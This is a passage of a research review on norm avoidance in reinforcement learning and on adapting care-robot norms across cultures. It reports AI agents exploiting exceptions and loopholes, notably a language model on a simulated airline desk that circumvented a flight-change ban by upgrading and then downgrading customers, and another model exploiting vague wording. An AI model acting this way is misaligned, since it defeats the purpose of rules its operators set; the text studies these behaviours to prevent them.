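Alcaraz calls this behaviour norm avoidance. To separate it from a violation, he gives the agent two signals for each norm. $C$ is −1 when the agent's behaviour does not comply with the norm and 0 otherwise. $D$ is −1 when an exception has defeated the norm, meaning that the norm does not currently apply, and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is

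$$V = \min(0,\, C - D).$$

A tram that speeds while on schedule has $C = -1$ and $D = 0$, so $V = -1$. A tram that speeds while late has $C = D = -1$, so $V = 0$, whether traffic delayed it or it ran slowly on purpose. An agent that learns only from $V$ therefore has no incentive to distinguish between the two kinds of delay.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a faulty reward while doing badly by the standard the designers intended. The robot that enters without knocking so that it can earn points for apologising is an example. In norm avoidance, the task reward may be correct. The tram does carry more passengers and arrive on time, but in a way the speed limit was meant to prevent. The distinction is less sharp if $V$ is part of the reward, since $V$ is then a faulty measure of compliance that the tram exploits. The distinction is still useful in practice, because correcting the task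 reward would not stop the tram from speeding.

The problem predates reinforcement learning with norms. Alcaraz traces it to 1990s deontic logic, particularly an example by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot about rules for holiday cottages. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. In a version that Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan discussed, owners with a dog ought to have a white fence, so an owner who wants a fence could get a dog. Later work added the notion of controllability, or whether the agent can bring about the relevant state itself. Something similar happened during the COVID-19 lockdowns, when dog adoptions rose, partly because owners were allowed out to walk their dogs.

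### A definition that convicts the wrong driver

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, proposed remedies and test cases for the problem, and Alcaraz's thesis develops them. The thesis defines a step as norm-avoidant if an exception has defeated the norm, the agent does not comply with it, and at least one of these conditions fails:

1. Something other than the agent caused the exception, and no route to the goal complies with the norm.
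2. The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant route would have avoided causing it.

Suppose a car may drive on the pavement only if the road is completely blocked, and a fallen tree blocks the only road to its goal. The car meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, because it has no fully compliant route to its goal. Failing one condition is enough for the car to count as avoiding the norm, although Alcaraz treats driving round the tree as correct. An agent with a single goal can never meet both conditions, because condition 1 requires that no compliant route exists and condition 2 requires that one does.

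Accepting either condition as an excuse would clear the car, but it would be too lenient in other cases. Suppose a tram falls behind because it is serving a crowded stop, which is one of its goals. It could legally make up the time by shortening its next stop, and Alcaraz treats that as the correct choice. Yet condition 2 seems to excuse the tram for speeding instead.

His verdicts on all six test cases fit a different rule. Not complying is acceptable only if the exception had an innocent origin and the agent has no compliant way left to reach its goal. The origin is innocent if the exception had an external cause or was an unavoidable by-product of compliant work towards another goal.

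### Computing who is responsible

To apply any such rule, the agent needs to know whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz has it learn a value $Q_D$ for each action, which estimates whether the norm will be defeated at some point afterwards:

$$Q_D(s,a) \leftarrow Q_D(s,a) + \alpha\left(\min\big(D,\ \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a')\big) - Q_D(s,a)\right).$$

Ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards along the route, but this update passes back only the lowest value. The signal $D$ repeats at every step while the exception lasts, so adding it up would make an agent look more responsible just because it took a longer route.

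The agent is responsible if it had a better option, that is, if some action $x$ satisfies

$$Q_D(s,x) > Q_D(s,a).$$

Suppose a tram that leaves on time has a 10% chance of being late because of traffic, while one that waits for more passengers will certainly be late. $Q_D$ is −0.1 for leaving and −1 for waiting. The tram is responsible for its lateness if it waits, but not if it leaves on time and traffic then delays it. The agent remembers this result, so it can't escape responsibility by letting some time pass before it speeds.

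The test has no threshold, so if one street carries a 10% risk of delay and another 9%, a tram that takes the first is responsible for any delay it meets there. Small errors in the learned values could have the same effect. Alcaraz uses a tolerance elsewhere for choosing actions, which might help here too, but his definition of responsibility does not include one.

### Three remedies and six cases

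The remedies are priority orderings, written here with the most important value first:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Lex:} \quad & Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_R \\
\text{Lex-C:} \quad & Q_V \succ Q_{C\dagger} \succ Q_G \succ Q_C \succ Q_R \\
\text{Lex-O:} \quad & Q_V \succ Q_{C\ddagger} \succ Q_G \succ Q_C \succ Q_R
\end{aligned}$$

$Q_V$ covers violations, $Q_C$ covers all non-compliance, and $Q_R$ is the task reward. $Q_{C\dagger}$ covers only non-compliance under exceptions the agent is responsible for, and the agent learns it after $Q_C$ and $Q_D$. $Q_G$ is the number of goals the agent expects to reach.

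Lex stops the tram from making itself late so that it can speed. But it doesn't stop a driver from using the pavement when there is a legal detour, because the driver did not block the road. Lex-C adds a preference for reaching goals, and then for reaching them in the most compliant way, so the driver takes the detour if there is one and the pavement if there isn't. Lex-O ("opportunist") also allows exceptions that the agent caused while taking a best route to some goal, if it could have followed that route without exploiting the exception.

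Alcaraz tests these on six small worlds. Two involve a household's energy agent, which may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. The agent can deliberately use slightly too little so that it can buy cheap energy to store. In one of the two worlds, it uses less because it shares energy with its neighbours, which is a goal in its own right.

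| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked road, no detour | Use the pavement | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2. Blocked road, legal detour | Take the detour | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Energy agent acting for itself | Do not buy | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 4. Energy agent sharing with neighbours | Share, then buy | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
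| 5. Tram at an ordinary stop | Leave on time | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 6. Tram at a crowded stop | Wait, then shorten the next stop | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |

In case 4, Lex and Lex-C share the energy but do not buy any. Alcaraz thinks the agent should reach both goals, but notes that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which then gets all six cases right.

The comparison with the reward-only agent exaggerates the benefit. In cases 3, 4 and 6, that agent violated the norm because its reward did not discourage violations. A better baseline would minimize violations first and maximize task reward second, like the priority orderings described earlier. Such an agent would never have broken the norm outright when it could avoid it, and its failures would have shown how much norm avoidance there was to prevent.

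### What the six cases leave open

Each world has only a handful of states, and the outcomes of actions are deterministic. Alcaraz built the worlds by varying the three factors his definition depends on: who caused the exception, whether there is a compliant route, and whether there is a second goal. Lex-O's perfect score therefore shows that it does what he intended, but not that an agent could learn this behaviour in a busy building. He did not test the remedies on the orange-ghost game.

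The designers also have to label the goals by hand, and the labels can determine whether Lex-O allows a behavior. In both tram cases, the tram waits to pick up more passengers. The main difference is that case 6 lists serving the crowded stop as a goal, while case 5 treats extra passengers only as a source of reward. If the tram in case 6 had no way to shorten its next stop, Lex-O would allow it to wait and then speed, because doing so reaches both goals and Lex-O excuses the lateness. A company that wanted faster trams could get them by adding a goal to the list.

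Responsibility in this sense also ignores intention. A tram that holds its doors for someone in a wheelchair is as responsible for its lateness as one that waits for extra fares. Alcaraz suggests reasoning about intentions explicitly and trying other definitions of responsibility. He also points out that agents could help one another avoid norms. For example, one care-home robot could park across the side corridor so that a second is allowed to cross the common room. The robot crossing the room would then not be the one responsible for the obstruction.

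### Evidence from larger settings

No one has published a test of these remedies in a larger world. The deep reinforcement-learning experiments by Neufeld and colleagues include an exception that allows Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. Agents trained with one algorithm ate about 1.9 blue ghosts and 0.05 orange ones per game, so they could use a permission. But this permission always applies, so an agent cannot bring it about.

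The earlier Pac-Man tests of the normative supervisor came closer. In one version, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost after it first broke the ban on eating them. Over 1,000 games, it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. Under the plain ban, it ate 43 ghosts, each of them a violation. The researchers suspected that it had learned from the extra points to get into positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. However, the rise from 43 to 55 violations is small enough to be due to chance.

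The clearest case outside a toy world involves a language model that was not trained by reward on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a simulated airline help desk whose policy bans changes to basic-economy flights. However, passengers may change cabin, and those in other cabins may change their flights. The model upgraded customers, changed their flights, and sometimes then moved them back to basic economy. It also cancelled bookings and made new ones, which exploits the wording of the ban rather than an exception to it. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to help customers in distress, such as one whose relative had died.

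Alcaraz argues that artificial agents cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions. That is plausible for his Q-learning agents, but the airline model wrote that it planned to upgrade first so that the change would be "within policy". For such models, at least, designers could check the written reasoning for avoidance, though a model may not write down everything that influences its behaviour.

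It is debatable whether upgrading first is an abuse. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the same airline rules and found that they don't specify whether a customer may combine the two steps. Answers from three other language models varied, both between models and across repeated attempts by the same model. On the two tasks that depend on this question, they gave the expected answer in 1 of 12 and 6 of 12 attempts. An airline might well allow customers to pay for an upgrade and then change their flight. Moving them back to basic economy afterwards is harder to defend, because it suggests that the upgrade was only a way around the ban.

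### Whether better wording would help

Anthropic reports that the airline model stopped this behaviour when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any way of changing a flight, not just direct changes. Cao also favours correcting the policy itself. The maintainers of the test had instead adjusted individual tasks, and as a result they allowed the upgrade route in one task and refused it in another under the same rule.

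A statement of purpose works only if the agent is disposed to respect it. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told language models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user's requests. When the user asked for "some" of them, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. The model exploited a loophole in wording rather than creating an exception, and the researchers had given it the conflicting goal. But reward also gives an agent a conflicting goal, so knowing a norm's purpose may not be enough to make the agent follow the norm.

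An agent trained from scratch by reward cannot read a statement of purpose, so its designers have to turn the purpose into conditions that software can check. For the tram, they could add a violation in the temporal logic used earlier:

$$\Diamond(\text{overstay} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{speeding}),$$

which penalises speeding at any time after the tram has stayed too long at a stop. This also catches the tram that waited for the wheelchair user. Exempting that case would require a further exception, and the tram might then learn to prefer stops where wheelchair users board.

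Software checks can close some loopholes even if the rules aren't reworded. Cao found two ambiguities in the rules of a simulated shop, but no agent could exploit them, because the ordering system rejected further changes once an order had been modified. The airline's rules were too complicated for its booking system to enforce in full. With only two examples, Cao cannot separate the effect of simpler rules from that of stricter software.

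Designers can also make an exception depend on something the agent does not control. The care home could allow the robot to cross the common room only when a nurse has requested the medicine, so picking up a packet would no longer be enough. This removes the easiest way to avoid the norm, but an agent can still choose when to act. The taxi in π-NoCCHIO's tests could not control the clock, but it waited until evening, when it was allowed to speed.

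## Norms that differ between cultures and change over time

A manufacturer that sells the care-home robot abroad has to decide which of the robot's norms still apply there. The ban on blocking fire doors can probably stay. The distance the robot keeps from residents and the side of the corridor it uses may have to change.

### How much people differ

In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues asked 8,943 people in 42 countries how close another person could come before a conversation felt uncomfortable. Participants marked the distance on a drawing of two figures, with a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. For strangers, the national averages ranged from about 79 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). Region did not reliably predict people's preferences.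 Saudi Arabia was among the five countries where people wanted the most distance, although Edward Hall had expected people in Arab countries to stand close together.

The main criticism, which the British Psychological Society also makes, is that people reported the distance they thought they would prefer, and nobody observed where they stood. Some samples were also small, such as Romania's, which had 56 people, 48 of them women. Women wanted more distance than men, but by less than 4 centimetres on average, so this imbalance explains little of Romania's result.

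The paper gives 135 centimetres as the average distance to strangers, which is too high to use as a worldwide default. Thirteen countries averaged 89 centimetres or less and none averaged much over 140, so the true average must be lower. The 135 matches the intercept of the paper's statistical model, which is the model's prediction when every predictor is zero.

People within a country also differ. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that the 614 Croatians wanted an average distance of 109 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 29. If their answers followed a bell curve, about one Croatian in seven wanted more distance than the average Romanian, and about one in seven wanted less than the average Argentinian. A robot that chooses its distance by country alone will therefore get it wrong for many people.

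*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured differences in moral judgement by asking people online whom a self-driving car should spare. It collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, and stronger in the "Southern" one, which includes Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The researchers suggest that this is because people there see rules broken more often and punished less. So people in two countries with the same traffic rule may disagree about how much a violation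 matters.

The participants chose to visit the website, so they do not represent their countries. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the survey has a more serious flaw because it had no option for equal treatment. They put simplified versions of the questions to 2,352 people in the US and the UK. When people had to choose between saving men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When another group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so.

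In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. They also reported that 585,531 of their users had set sliders that allowed a neutral answer. These users still favoured the young. Their earlier choices had also favoured people of high status, but on the sliders they most often wanted people of high and low status to be treated equally. The sliders started at positions based on each user's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers. Neither side compared countries in this exchange, so it is unclear how much of the cultural variation would remain if people could choose equality.

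### Whether people hold robots to human norms

Experiments suggest that people judge robots and humans by different standards. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites over 80 randomised experiments in which people judged machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, used a dilemma in which a human or robot can sacrifice one person to save four. People blamed humans more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, but blamed robots more for doing nothing.

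People's judgements of a rescue robot can depend on who caused the accident as well as on how many lives the robot saves. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, eight experiments with 3,752 people, participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident.

These experiments concern life and death, so they provide little evidence about norms in corridors and queues. For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults which norms should apply in seven more everyday relationships, such as teacher and student or customer and seller, when both parties were human or when one was an AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care to the AI, even when they strongly endorsed those norms between humans. However, the study described the AI as superintelligent, so people may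 have different opinions about a robot that carries trays.

Expectations of robots also vary between countries. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, surveyed people in Germany and Japan about cleaning robots in public places. The German respondents were more willing to accept the robots' presence. Their acceptance depended directly on how useful the robots seemed and how angry they made people, while that of the Japanese respondents depended on trust, surprise and fear. The survey measured whether people accept a robot at all, not how they think it should behave.

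*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants from the US and China differed over whether robots should be proactive or passive. In a care home, this preference could determine whether a robot offers a resident water or waits for her to ask. The paper also cites evidence that people's individual cultural values are a better predictor than their nationality of how they include robots socially.

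### Adapting the robot to a community

The manufacturer could train a separate policy for each community. This assumes that the manufacturer knows the communities in advance, that there are few enough to train for, and that people within each one largely agree. The Croatian figures suggest the last assumption fails for personal distance. That assumption is safer for the choice of which side to pass on, because people in a corridor need to settle on the same side.

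Instead, the manufacturer could train one policy that takes the community as an input and have the robot infer which community it is in. Suppose that 90% of people keep right in one community and 10% in the other, and the robot starts undecided. After it sees two people keep right, its estimate that it is in the first community is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99 .$$

Personal distance is much harder to infer this way. Suppose people prefer an average distance of 109 centimetres in one community and 79 in the other, with a standard deviation of 29 in both. Observing someone who prefers 109 centimetres raises the probability the robot assigns to the first community only from 50% to 63%. The robot would do better to adjust to that person directly.

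This approach also assumes that the right community is among the candidates. If a home has its own norm, such as keeping to the window side so that residents can hold the handrail opposite, a robot whose only candidates are "keep left" and "keep right" will choose whichever better fits the behavior it observes. Learning from local sanctions, as described earlier, avoids this problem but requires the robot to observe people objecting.

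A third approach lets people on site adjust the robot's behaviour through settings. Some reward-trained policies take a weight for each objective as input, and designers can change the penalties in an ordered restraining bolt. This approach assumes that the settings cover the norms that matter and that whoever sets them knows the place and has the right to decide.

### Setting the norms on site with SoGuDiff

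*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a navigation system four settings that control how much distance the robot keeps, which side it passes on, how readily it yields, and how much it avoids driving through groups. Each ranges from −1 to +1. Higher values make the robot more considerate, except in the passing setting, where positive values mean keeping right and negative values mean keeping left.

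SoGuDiff plans paths with a diffusion model and does not learn from reward. The model is trained to remove noise from example paths. To plan, it starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a new path of 32 positions covering the next 1.6 seconds. The training paths came from another planner, which minimised a hand-written social cost, so they reflect the designers' norms rather than norms learned from recordings of people.

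Each training example had at most one setting away from zero. To combine settings, the planner estimates the noise in a path several times. Write $\epsilon(c)$ for its estimate given only the scene $c$, and $\epsilon(c, s_i)$ for its estimate given the scene and setting $s_i$. With the values used in the experiments, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(c) + \sum_i w_i\left[\epsilon(c, s_i) - \epsilon(c)\right], \qquad \sum_i w_i = 5 .$$

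The bracket isolates the effect of one setting, and $w_i$ amplifies it. The planner generates five paths this way and picks one based on progress, smoothness and collisions. A separate step adjusts this path to account for the robot's physical limits and the obstacles around it. If that fails, the robot stops.

Schaible and colleagues varied one setting at a time in 500 simulated encounters and left the others at zero:

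| Setting varied | Measure | At −1 | At 0 | At +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Average distance to the nearest person | 2.27 m | 2.38 m | 3.28 m |
| Passing side | Side score (+1 is always right, −1 always left) | −0.705 | +0.071 | +0.763 |
| Yielding | Time spent less than 1.5 seconds from a collision | 1.03% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| Groups | Time spent between people walking together | 20.00% | 17.97% | 7.54% |

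None of these settings caused a collision. The passing setting takes effect abruptly rather than gradually, since +0.5 already gives a score of +0.744. The settings' effects also overlap. Raising the distance setting to +1 eliminated driving between people walking together, which the group setting did not.

Each setting has less effect when it is combined with others. With all four at +1, the side score fell from +0.763 to +0.405. If each encounter counts as +1 or −1, the robot kept right in about 70% of encounters instead of 88%. Schaible and colleagues think this is because the active settings share a total weight of 5, which leaves 1.25 for each. When they asked for close passing and consideration for groups together, the robot spent 17.23% of its time between people in a group, hardly less than with neutral settings. A care home that wants a cautious robot that also keeps right would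 therefore have to test the settings together, not just separately.

The simulated pedestrians did not react to the robot. Schaible and colleagues also ran their method on a real wheeled robot and filmed visibly different styles, but they did not ask people whether its behavior fit their norms. The researchers leave automatic selection of the settings based on the surroundings to future work, so a person still has to choose them. No combination of the four settings would keep the robot from crossing in front of the television.

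### Why averaging can satisfy nobody

The manufacturer might prefer to avoid these choices by training one robot on data from everywhere. Suppose it sells robots to two homes, one where everyone keeps right and one where everyone keeps left, and each robot passes 100 people a day. A robot trained equally on data from both might keep right half the time, much like SoGuDiff at its neutral setting, and so be on the wrong side 50 times a day in each home. With SoGuDiff's passing setting at +1 in the first home and −1 in the second, the robots would be on the wrong side about 12 times a day in the first and 15 in the second.

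A robot that always kept right would also average 50 mistakes a day across the two homes. All of them would be in the second home, but residents there could at least learn what to expect, which nobody can do with a robot that switches sides.

Averaging people's paths is worse than averaging their personal distances. If people in one home pass 60 centimetres to the right of an oncoming person and people in another pass 60 centimetres to the left, the average path runs straight into the person. A diffusion planner can avoid this error because it can represent both paths and choose one. With personal distance, a robot that keeps 109 centimetres from everyone gets too close to the average Romanian, but only takes a slightly longer route than necessary around the average Argentinian.

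### When the norms change

A robot that fits its community's norms can still become outdated. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2023) compared two international surveys with nearly 14,000 responses in total, one from two years before the pandemic and the other from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had grown by 54%, with increases in every country and every type of relationship. If the average Croatian's preference grew by that much, it rose from 109 to 168 centimetres, and a robot trained on the older data would come 59 centimetres too close. These were again stated preferences, and people also reported touching one another more often than before. If preferences have fallen since, a robot retrained in 2021 may now keep too far away.

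How hard a norm is to update depends on where it is stored. Staff can change a setting as easily as a written rule, but a learned norm needs new data and retraining. The robot also needs a way to detect that its norms are out of date.

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda without experiments. It describes people, organisations and their software agents as being in equilibrium when the norms fit the values of those who live under them. When norms and values no longer match, the organisation can revise the norms, or the members can reconsider their values. A vaccination requirement that outlasts its pandemic is an example of an outdated norm.

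Ajmeri and colleagues call for research on two tipping points: when a change in values is large enough to force a change in norms, and when a norm is so widely accepted that it changes people's values. They also distinguish the speeds at which circumstances, norms and values change. Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but people cannot coordinate if norms change too quickly. A robot that changed its passing side after every encounter would be as unpredictable as one that averaged two communities' norms.

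Ajmeri and colleagues propose treating repeated violations and complaints as signs that a norm no longer fits, while a single violation may be noise. This is risky for a care-home robot. If the staff prop the fire door open every day, the robot sees the same pattern as if they had all stopped observing an outdated distancing rule. The robot needs information about each norm's purpose to distinguish the two cases. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want measures that also record whether a norm promotes people's values and whether people comply out of conviction or fear, but nobody has yet built these measures into a working system.

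Robots can also change the norms they are meant to follow. Suppose people keep 100 centimetres apart and robots make up a share $q$ of the traffic in the recordings. At each retraining, the designers set the robots' distance 10% above the recorded average, to be safe. If $d_t$ is the robots' distance after $t$ retrainings, then

$$d_{t+1} = 1.1\left[(1-q) \times 100 + q\, d_t\right].$$

When robots are 10% of the traffic, their distance settles at about 111 centimetres. At 50% it settles at 122, and at 80% at 183, although people's own behaviour has not changed. Designers can prevent this increase by leaving robots out of the recordings. If people gradually copy the robots, however, the distance keeps growing, and this is harder to stop because the recordings then show people who have already adapted. These results are calculated, not observed, and Ajmeri and colleagues note that few studies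 model how norms and values change together.

### When the local norm is unjust

A robot that adapts to local norms will also adapt to unjust ones, such as talking over care-home residents with dementia. Awad and colleagues found that people in countries with more economic inequality more strongly favoured saving characters of high status. A self-driving car that followed this preference would protect the rich at the expense of the poor. Similarly, if care-home residents shun one man and complain whenever the robot brings him lunch before them, a robot that learns from their disapproval will serve him last.

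One reply is that law or rights should limit what a robot may learn. Awad and colleagues cite a German ethics commission's 2017 proposal to forbid driverless cars from distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. Bigman and Gray suggest that cars can meet such a standard by ignoring these features or never detecting them. Such limits guard well against the worst cases and do not depend on what the majority wants. But laws also differ between countries, can be unjust, and rarely cover matters as small as the order in which people get lunch. Ignoring a feature is also not always enough. If the shunned man always sits at the corner table, the robot can learn to serve that table last without knowing anything about him.

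Another reply is that the people affected should agree on the norms. Ajmeri and colleagues propose using methods from voting theory and argumentation to choose fairly and transparently between possible revisions. This would give the shunned man a say but might not protect him. If nine residents each gain 1 point from getting lunch before him and he loses 5, the average is still positive. Giving everyone a veto would protect him, but it could also let one person who benefits from an unjust norm block its revision. Some people cannot take part, such as visitors who have not arrived yet and some residents with advanced dementia. Others may agree only because they depend on the staff.

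Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role instead of the preferences of particular people. A carer's role includes looking after every resident, whatever the others think of him, so a robot held to that standard would serve the man when his turn came. This approach handles the lunch case best, because it gives the robot a reason to disregard the complaints. But roles are also products of a culture, and some, such as a servant who must never contradict a guest, include the injustice. The robot's role is also unclear. Reinecke and colleagues' respondents applied different norms to humans and AI even when both had the same job, so the standards for a human carer may not carry over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the relevant stakeholders to negotiate these standards, which again leaves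 open who takes part and who can be outvoted.
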